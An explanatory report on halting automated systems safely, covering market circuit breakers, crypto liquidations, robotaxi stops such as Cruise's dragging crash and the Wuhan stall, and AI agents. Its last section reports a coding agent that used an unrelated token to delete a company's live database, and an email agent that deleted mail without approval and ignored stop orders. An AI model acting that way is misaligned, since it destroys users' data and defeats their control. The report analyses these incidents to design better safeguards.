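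Shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because the prices looked wrong. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some remaining orders were placeholders at absurd prices, so a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

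The United States' market-wide circuit breaker, in place since 1988, was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and the lowest threshold was 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

### The dispute over the cause

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) summarises several rival explanations. The data firm Nanex studied the fund company's trades and found that most of them took place after the market had reached its low. By the regulators' own figures, the program sold more than half of the order after 2:45, but it had already sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before that. That is still a great deal of selling, so Nanex's finding weakens the official account less than it appears to.

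Nanex's other finding is harder to rebut. The program waited for buyers to accept its prices instead of accepting theirs, which should have moved the market less.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) point to a breakdown in the links between markets. Traders normally keep an asset's price equal across markets by buying it where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. According to INSEAD Knowledge, this trading broke down just before the crash, and the shares in which it first failed were the first to collapse. A large seller in one market then had to rely on buyers in that market alone. This fits the regulators' account quite well, since it helps explain why an order that the whole market could have absorbed did so much damage in one part of it. Menkveld and Yueshen accept that the evidence is only suggestive.

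In 2015 the US government also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders to move the price without intending to trade. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, puts Sarao's alleged profits at $40 million. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but he is unlikely to have caused the crash, because he had switched off his program at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

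The dispute matters less than it might seem for designing a halt, because the Chicago pause did not depend on knowing who was selling or why. The pause is weaker evidence that five seconds is long enough, since buyers might have returned without it. A committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

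### Present American circuit breakers

Regulators first responded in June 2010 with a rule for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The halt came only after someone had traded at a bad price, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the rule from 2013. It prohibits trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading in the share only if the market stays at the edge of the band.

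| Circuit breaker | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% | Another 15-minute stop |
| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Single share, large companies and some funds | Price stuck for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its average over the past five minutes | Trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes |
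| Single share, most others above $3 | The same, with a 10% limit | The same |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, and neither can do so from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. The price limits on individual shares are wider for those with very low prices, and they double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

### Do halts calm markets or draw prices down?

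The argument for a halt is that it gives people time to find out what has happened, check their systems and bring in money to buy. The main argument against it is the "magnet effect". A trader who expects the market to halt after a 7 per cent fall has a reason to sell when it has fallen 5 per cent, and if enough traders do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The thresholds were so close that traders who had waited through the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. On 7 January the market reopened after the first halt and hit the 7 per cent limit within a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the system that night, after it had been in force for four trading days. Share prices were also falling for other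 reasons, so the case does not show how strong the magnet effect was, but it is a good argument for keeping thresholds well apart.

On 24 August 2015, halts in single American shares disrupted trading in the funds that held them. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade as a single share. Specialist firms keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by trading one against the other. With parts of the baskets paused, these firms could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses, so many of them withdrew. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter. Some of the pauses then slowed the recovery, because the price bands also limited how fast funds could rise.

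A pause in one security can therefore damage others that depend on it. The exchanges later changed how a paused security reopens. If buyers and sellers cannot agree on a price within the permitted range, the pause continues and the range widens.

The market-wide breakers had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
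| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | Within seconds of the 9:30 opening | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. An industry group that reviewed the four halts concluded that they had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members included the exchanges that operate the breakers.

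These halts are a poor test of the magnet effect. Three came within about five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for prices to be drawn towards the halt threshold. Stock index futures then had their own 5 per cent limit outside normal hours, which may have held back selling that arrived all at once on those mornings. Only the halt on 18 March came in the middle of a trading day, and the index closed above the level at which trading had stopped. The halts do not seem to have made a very bad month noticeably worse, but nobody knows whether they made it better, because nobody can observe the same days without them.

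### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges, and no single trading halt covers them all. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts on a coin's price that have no end date, and traders often borrow heavily to buy them. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that if a trader puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position, a 10 per cent fall in price uses up the whole $1,000. To avoid a loss of its own, the exchange liquidates the position, or closes it by force, before the price falls that far. The forced sale pushes the price down, which can trigger the next liquidation.

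On 10 October 2025 the US government threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell sharply. The worst of the liquidation cascade began at 20:50 UTC. According to Amberdata, exchanges liquidated $6.93 billion of positions in the next 40 minutes. CoinGecko reports that they liquidated $3.21 billion of this in a single minute, and that bitcoin ended down 14.5 per cent.

The total value of the liquidations is uncertain. The usual figure, from the data firm CoinGlass, is more than $19 billion across 1.6 million accounts, but Amberdata counted only $9.89 billion over 14 hours. The two firms probably covered different exchanges and periods. Liquidations are also hard to count. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, one of the largest exchanges, no longer publishes its individual liquidations. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) warns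 that the trading log it uses records each liquidation on both sides of a trade, so simply adding up the entries counts it twice. Even the higher figure was only about 0.47 per cent of the value of all cryptocurrencies, a share that The National (2025) puts slightly above those of two episodes in 2021.

The law firm Seward & Kissel says each crypto exchange had adopted its own safeguards or none, and argues that the lack of a common system made the fall worse. Outages did stop trading on some exchanges. White reports accusations that exchanges used "technical difficulties" to protect themselves at their customers' expense, and finds the pattern of outages suspicious. Whatever the reason, an unannounced outage at one exchange is about the worst kind of halt, because its customers can't add money or close their positions while prices keep moving elsewhere.

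The exchanges relied on a last resort called auto-deleveraging instead of halting trading. When liquidations leave a loss that an exchange's reserves can't cover, the exchange forcibly closes the positions of traders who are winning. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that the exchange does this immediately and by a fixed rule because it can't use ordinary debt collection against many of its customers. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) records that several major exchanges used auto-deleveraging that night.

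At one of them, Hyperliquid, $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes left a deficit of $304.5 million, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). The exchange took $704.6 million from winning traders to cover it, about 2.3 times the deficit. The paper gives the excess as eightfold, which does not match these figures. Some of the winning positions were hedges. If a trader owned a coin on one exchange and had bet against it on another, the second exchange could close the bet and leave the trader holding the falling coin. A firm faces a similar problem when its kill function cancels its protective orders along with the rest.

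A common halt might have given buyers time to return, as the Chicago pause did in 2010. But with so much borrowed money involved, losses can keep growing while trading is closed, and an exchange that can't sell a customer's position during the halt may face a larger deficit when it reopens. Share markets mostly avoid this problem.

The harder problem is who would order a halt. In March 2022, when a surge in nickel prices threatened to exhaust the funds that cover traders' defaults, the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading for more than a week and cancelled most of a day's trades. It could do this because it ran the main market for nickel futures. No crypto exchange has a comparable position in its market, and no regulator has authority over all of them. If one exchange had halted alone, its customers would probably have sold on the others.

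## Choosing a safe state: when stopping causes harm

Unlike a halted market, a halted car can block traffic. It may stop at a kerb, on a railway crossing or in the middle lane of an expressway, so its designers have to decide beforehand where it should stop.

When a driverless car can't finish its trip, it should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, a classification of automated driving by the engineering society SAE International, which defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that J3016 disclaims any safety purpose. A car stopped in a live traffic lane with its hazard lights on can therefore meet the definition.

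In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that he has argued for four years for a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet to count. He bases this on the levels in the same SAE document. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its operating area, while a Level 3 car needs a person ready to help. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a lane of moving traffic to wait for remote help where a human driver would not pause.

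### Stop in the lane, pull over or keep going

The minimal risk condition covers at least three different choices.

| Choice | What the car has to know | What has to keep working | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | That no vehicle behind will run into it as it brakes | Brakes, for a few seconds | Other vehicles hit it later, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Where the road edge is, and that nobody is beside, in front of or under the car | Steering, brakes and close-range sensing, for perhaps half a minute | It hits or drags someone it has lost track of |
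| Continue to a safer place | The route and all the traffic along it | Nearly everything, for several minutes | The fault gets worse on the way |

Driving further before stopping usually gets the car to a better place, but it requires more information and the car has to keep working for longer. The right choice therefore depends on which abilities the fault has disabled. A car that loses its phone signal can still detect the road as well as before, so it has little reason to stop in traffic. A car that has just hit something may no longer be able to detect what is around its wheels, and it needs that information to pull over. In San Francisco in 2023, a car moved when it should have stayed where it was. Many cars in Wuhan in 2026 had the opposite problem and remained stopped in places where they should probably have kept driving.

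### The Cruise accident, step by step

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

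Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed what followed. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's timings with those in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk, and the robotaxi is accelerating through 5.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
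| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards picks her up only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
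| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". But Exponent found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. The stopping formula gives the same result. At 18.4 mph, with brakes as good as those on Uber's test car in Tempe, the robotaxi would have needed about 3.8 metres to stop. That left it roughly a third of a second to react, but it took about half a second.

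The software also had earlier warnings. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman crossed, but it did not account for a possible collision between two other road users. The car had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone when the car got there. The extra speed left less time to respond to whatever happened next. Koopman notes that California law tells drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

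The stop at 1.78 seconds was the right response, but it lasted a twentieth of a second. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. That classification relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when the car's own bodywork largely hid the woman from its laser scanners. Because of a map error, the software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, so the car moved off to find that lane.

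Exponent found no hardware or software failure, just as the NTSB had found no failed component in Tempe. Both systems worked as built, but their designers had not built them for the situations they were in.

### Which checks would have kept the car still

The simplest protection is a rule that a car that has hit something stays where it is until a person has checked the scene. Cruise had remote assistants who could do this. They connected within five seconds of the impact and reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. If the software had waited for their permission to move, they would very probably have kept the car still. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a short time.

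Without any human help, the car's software could also have checked, before moving off, that it could account for every person it had recently been tracking. In Koopman's version of this check, the position of all vulnerable road users, including anyone who may be under the car, must be unambiguous. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for 36 seconds and lost her before the car hit something the software could not identify. The software had braked on the presumption that the obstacle might be a person, but it dropped that presumption after the collision. A system that treats missing information as a failed check, as Citigroup's trading screen should have done with its missing price, would not have moved the car.

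The software could also have checked whether pulling over would have any benefit. With a correct map, it would have found none. But a map error would have made this check fail too, so it is a poor one to rely on alone.

The last opportunity came during the pullover. At 3.8 seconds the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later the software entered a degraded mode. Exponent described this as triggering an immediate stop, but Koopman found elsewhere in the same report that the mode slows the car gradually, and the car took another three seconds to stop. The stop still probably spared her much worse injuries, because the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. A wheel-slip check can only limit an injury, since the car has to be moving before the wheel can slip.

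Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move so soon after a collision because it had been criticized for earlier incidents in which stalled cars blocked traffic, including a long line of them in the city's North Beach district that August. He offers no direct evidence, but Cruise did have an incentive to keep its cars from blocking streets. City officials could see every blocked street, whereas the danger of moving after a crash stayed hidden until a crash happened in which moving caused harm.

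Someone also has to make sure that a stopped system stays stopped. Emergency responders reached the car about eight minutes after the collision and had to ask the remote assistants, through the car's communication system, to keep it in place while they freed the woman. A bystander had called the responders, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had also called them.

Cruise paid for both reports, and Koopman advises readers to assume they show the company in the best possible light. Cruise did not point out the dragging in its meetings with regulators the next day, and on 24 October California suspended the company's driverless permits. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

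### Wuhan: at least 100 cars that stayed put

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across Wuhan. Zhang (2026) summarises the police statement in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Calls to the police hotline began at about 8:57 p.m., and police found several cars stopped in the road. After a preliminary investigation, they attributed the stoppage to a system failure. They reported that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

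The number of cars is less certain. A Reuters report in The Standard attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video, while the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. A Chinese column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100.

Accounts also differ on collisions. The column describes several rear-end crashes, and Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) mentions collisions too. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, more cautiously attributes them to videos circulating online. These accounts are all consistent with the police finding of no injuries, and some minor crashes are likely given where the cars had stopped.

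The robotaxis' doors opened, and some passengers walked away. Others were afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. One passenger quoted in Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among lorries.

The cars' screens displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger who waited ten minutes, pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

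The service was running again in some outer districts by August 2026. By early September, FintecDaily reported, Baidu had published neither a cause nor a description of its repairs, although a city official had promised in April that the findings would be made public. According to the column on 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a strategy of stopping on the spot, but the column cites no source. The agent who answered the SOS call also blamed a network fault. That explanation fits what happened, but the account of a customer service agent on a chaotic evening is weak evidence.

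Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that national authorities stopped issuing new Level 4 licences and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews.

### How the risk grows while a car stands in traffic

A stop in a live lane may be safe enough for a minute and dangerous after an hour, because every driver who comes up behind has to notice the car and avoid it. If each one fails to do so with probability p, and n drivers arrive, then:

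**chance of at least one collision = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose, for illustration, that the lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and one driver in 100,000 would hit the stopped car. In five minutes 100 vehicles arrive, and the chance of a collision is 0.1 per cent. After two hours 2,400 have arrived, and the chance has risen to 2.4 per cent. If 100 cars each stood in such a lane for two hours, the city should expect two or three crashes. In real traffic a queue would soon form, which would slow approaching drivers, but new arrivals could still hit the back of it.

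The promise of help within five minutes was in effect part of the safety design. If stopping in the lane is acceptable only because help will come quickly, Baidu needs enough people to quickly reach every car that might stop at the same time.

### San Francisco: a queue for permission

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

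Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can usually cross without help. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, and their requests came so close together that a backlog formed, leaving some cars waiting for an answer in streets that were already jammed.

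A queue like this can go from no delay to a very long one without much warning. While requests arrive faster than workers can answer them:

**waiting time = (arrival rate − answering rate) × time since the surge began ÷ answering rate**

For example, ten workers who each answer two requests a minute can together handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrived each minute, hardly any car would wait. If 30 arrived, the backlog would grow by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests would be waiting, and a car that stopped to send a new one could block the road for 15 minutes before a worker got to it. Waymo's post doesn't give staff numbers, waiting times or the number of cars that stalled, so we can't tell how closely this example matches what happened.

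Smith also suggests that the power cut might have taken down mobile networks, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports his third suggestion, that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning a flood of requests. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. When that happens, answering requests in the order they arrive is the wrong method, because a car with permission to move still can't do so if the car blocking it is waiting for permission.

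Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes part of a safeguard. Waymo explained that it set up the confirmations out of caution when its service was young and is now adapting them to a bigger fleet. That is reasonable if the cars handle such junctions as well as it believes. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, though the post doesn't give the number of mistakes.

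### When every car depends on the same thing

A car that stops when it loses contact is fail-safe in the ordinary sense, and it might well pass a test involving only one car. But stopping causes trouble when many cars lose contact at the same time.

When cars are designed to stop if they lose their connection, the disruption depends on how many lose it at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 loses its connection for one hour in every thousand. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.1 cars are stopped at any moment, and three or more are stopped less than 0.02 per cent of the time, so a couple of recovery crews can easily cope. If all the failures come from one server, the fleet runs normally for 999 hours and then all 100 cars stop at once. Each car is as reliable as before, but five crews that need half an hour per car would take ten hours to clear the roads.

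A failure that stops many systems at once often hinders their rescue too. In San Francisco, the power cut put out the traffic lights, which increased demand for remote help, and the resulting jams blocked streets that recovery crews had to use. In Wuhan, some passengers could not get through on the emergency line. In the Flash Crash, trading firms' automatic pauses together had a similar effect.

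Robotaxi companies depend on centralised cloud systems, which make a mass stop possible and which Tech Brew blames. A company can keep its central system and still reduce the damage by letting each car park itself without outside help. Cars can connect to more than one mobile network. Their software can request confirmation less often when the queue is long, as long as the request concerns only efficiency or mild doubt. Smith and his fellow scholar Matt Wansley have also called for emergency plans, written with help from local officials, that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overstretched retrieval crews.

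### What China's new standard asks for

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, four months after the Wuhan stoppage. One of Baidu's companies helped to draft the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that cars must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and that the standard sets requirements for when and how they carry out their minimal risk strategy.

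According to the column on 凤凰网科技, the version sent for approval in June required the car to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The car may not leave the problem to a remote assistant. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

A car that brakes to a halt in the middle lane is also using its own systems, so a lot depends on what the inspectors accept as "reasonable". Comparing the car with a competent human should help them, because a taxi driver whose phone loses its signal on a ring road does not stop there. If inspectors apply that test strictly, it would set the minimum standard Smith has been asking for.

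Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing or demonstrating driverless cars to dispatch staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that warns readers to check it against the official texts. The rules also require one remote safety officer for each car by default, or one for every three cars with approval. Such a ratio would greatly shorten a queue like San Francisco's, but it gives up much of the saving from removing the driver and doesn't help if the connection has failed.

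### Lac-Mégantic: a stop that needed an engine

A system can also stop in a sensible place but not stay there. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running. Its compressor supplied air to the locomotives' brakes, which helped hold the train.

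After he left, the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire and shut the engine down, as the railway's instructions required. The air then slowly leaked away. Shortly before one in the morning, the brakes could no longer hold the train, and it rolled about seven miles downhill into the town, where it derailed at 65 mph. The oil caught fire and 47 people died.

Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26. The engineer had set seven and tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he could not tell whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. The Board also found that a safety device on the lead locomotive could have applied the train's brakes when the power went off, but the railway had not wired it to do so.

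Everyone who dealt with the Lac-Mégantic train that night could see that it had stopped, but nobody checked what was holding it in place. A heavy lorry's spring brakes hold when the air runs out, while the locomotives' air brakes release, yet a vehicle stopped by either looks the same from the outside. For any stopped state, a designer should list everything that must keep working for it to remain safe, then check what happens if each item fails. The train needed a running engine to maintain its air pressure, and the cars in Wuhan needed every driver who came up behind them to pay attention, which is harder to guarantee.

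### A decision table for stopping a car

The choice between stopping and continuing often depends on how soon help will arrive. Suppose a car that normally crashes once in 500,000 kilometres develops a fault on an expressway, two kilometres before an exit. We can compare the risk of driving to the exit with the invented figures above for the stopped car.

| Choice | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
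| Continue to the exit, with a fault that makes a crash 50 times as likely | 0.02% |
| Stop in the lane, with help in five minutes | 0.1% |
| Continue to the exit, with a fault that makes a crash 1,000 times as likely | 0.4% |
| Stop in the lane, with help in two hours | 2.4% |

A car with a mild fault should continue. A car with a severe fault should stop if help is close, but driving slowly to the exit is better than standing in the lane for two hours. The comparison treats all crashes as equally bad, which is a weakness because a lorry hitting a stationary car at full speed is worse than most crashes.

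No standard prescribes the responses below. They apply the reasoning from these cases to a car with no one at the wheel.

| Fault | Surroundings | Safest response |
|---|---|---|
| The car has hit something, or may have | City street | Brake fully and stay. Call the emergency services, and move only after a person has checked around and under the car |
| The same | Railway crossing with a train due | Unlock the doors, tell passengers to leave and alert the railway. A remote assistant decides at once whether the car can move clear |
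| Smoke or a battery fire | Any road | Stop at the nearest place where passengers can step out away from traffic, unlock the doors and call the fire service |
| The forward sensors fail | Expressway | Slow down gradually with hazard lights on, and use the shoulder if the remaining sensors cover that side. Otherwise stop in the lane and ask police to close it |
| The connection fails, and sensors and brakes work | Expressway | Keep pace with traffic to the next exit, then park |
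| The same | City street | Park at the first legal space away from junctions and fire stations, without waiting for approval |
| Traffic lights fail and remote assistants have a backlog | Many junctions at once | Cross as at a four-way stop if the way is clearly free. The company takes no new bookings and parks its cars in groups |
| The main brakes weaken | Hill | Slow down with the motor, stop on level ground if possible, and set a mechanical brake that holds without power |

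The table works only if the car diagnoses the situation correctly, so each row should require as little diagnosis as possible. Cruise's software misidentified the type of collision but did detect that one had occurred, which would have been enough to keep the car still under the first row. A car that cannot tell which of two rows applies should choose the response that would do less harm if wrong. That means staying still after a possible collision with a person, because waiting a minute unnecessarily does little harm, and driving on after losing its connection on an expressway.

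## Stopping AI agents that act through software

An AI agent can be harder to locate than a car that has stopped in the wrong place, because it acts through passwords and commands sent to other companies' computers, often faster than its owner can follow. It may also hand part of its work to other agents that keep running after it stops. The failures still resemble those of earlier automated systems. Several owners of AI agents have relied on written rules that no software enforced, as Knight Capital did with its position limit.

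### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what happened:

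1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data.
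4. The agent sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms could not find their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

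Railway gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts describe the same command but differ on how much protection Railway offered.

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Did narrower tokens exist? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, for a single workspace, project or environment, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
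| Could a customer undo a deletion? | No | Yes, for 48 hours from the dashboard, but not through the older route that the agent used |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept copies at another site |

Crane wrote while his business was still in trouble, and Railway was defending a product. Both are partly right about the tokens. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists work in fewer places, but only those in a system meant for outside apps also limit which actions are allowed there. A token limited to the live project could presumably still have deleted that project's database.

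The recovery shows that at least one copy of the data had survived. But Crane could not see it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether a recovery was possible.

### Why an instruction is not a stopping mechanism

Crane's project had written safety rules, and Cursor adds its own. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks versions of code. As quoted, the rule did not mention storage volumes, so the model would have had to infer that it covered them. No other program checked whether the model had done so.

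An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began clearing the inbox.

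At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed three different orders to stop, but the agent carried on. She then ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. Both versions are based on Yue's account and screenshots, though she had little to gain from a story that embarrassed her.

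OpenClaw apparently had a working stop command. According to a reply to Yue in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026), sending the word "stop" by itself would have ended the run. An ordinary program compares each message with a list of stop phrases and halts the agent if one matches. It passes any other message to the model as more text to take into account. Yue's orders all contained other words, so they went to the model and did not trigger the stop.

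About a day later, an update added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), covering two of her three orders. The phrase must still be the entire message. That is a poor design for an emergency, because a frightened person has to remember the right wording. A button on the phone that signaled the same program directly would not require the user to remember any wording.

The difference between the two routes explains why a prompt cannot stop anything. A model computes each step from all the text in front of it, and an instruction in that text makes some steps less likely without ruling any out. Suppose a model respects a rule 99.9 per cent of the time, and each occasion is independent of the others:

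**chance of at least one violation = 1 − 0.999ⁿ**

After 1,000 occasions the chance is 63 per cent. Good instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often an agent runs into its real limits. But if a single violation can destroy a company's records, something other than the model has to prevent it.

### Narrow permissions

The most reliable way to limit an agent is to withhold the credentials for anything it never needs to do. An agent that tests code does not need access to live customer data. If it sends a delete command without the right permission, the receiving computer rejects it, regardless of the model's reasoning about the task.

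This works only if the agent can't find other credentials, as the one at PocketOS did. Its owner should therefore run it in a separate environment that contains only the agent's own tokens. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a dedicated Railway service that issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and leaves none in files. An agent can still use one of the service's permitted tools on the wrong target, so he goes too far in saying that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

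Narrow permissions also cost time. Each missing one interrupts the work until somebody grants it, which tempts people to grant everything at the start.

### Deletion that waits

Railway changed its API within days of the incident so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours. This increases the time available to stop a deletion from nine seconds to two days, and nobody has to work out in advance which deletions are mistakes.

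Two days is not long for a firm that closes at weekends. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the period would have run out on Sunday afternoon. The wait can also be inconvenient. In a help-forum thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer who wanted to delete a leftover volume that nobody could shorten the wait. Keeping the wait fixed is sensible, because an agent holding the customer's credentials could use any shortcut that the customer could.

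Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered hers, but sending a payment or leaking a password is harder to undo. Software has to hold such actions before carrying them out, for example by queuing outgoing emails for ten minutes.

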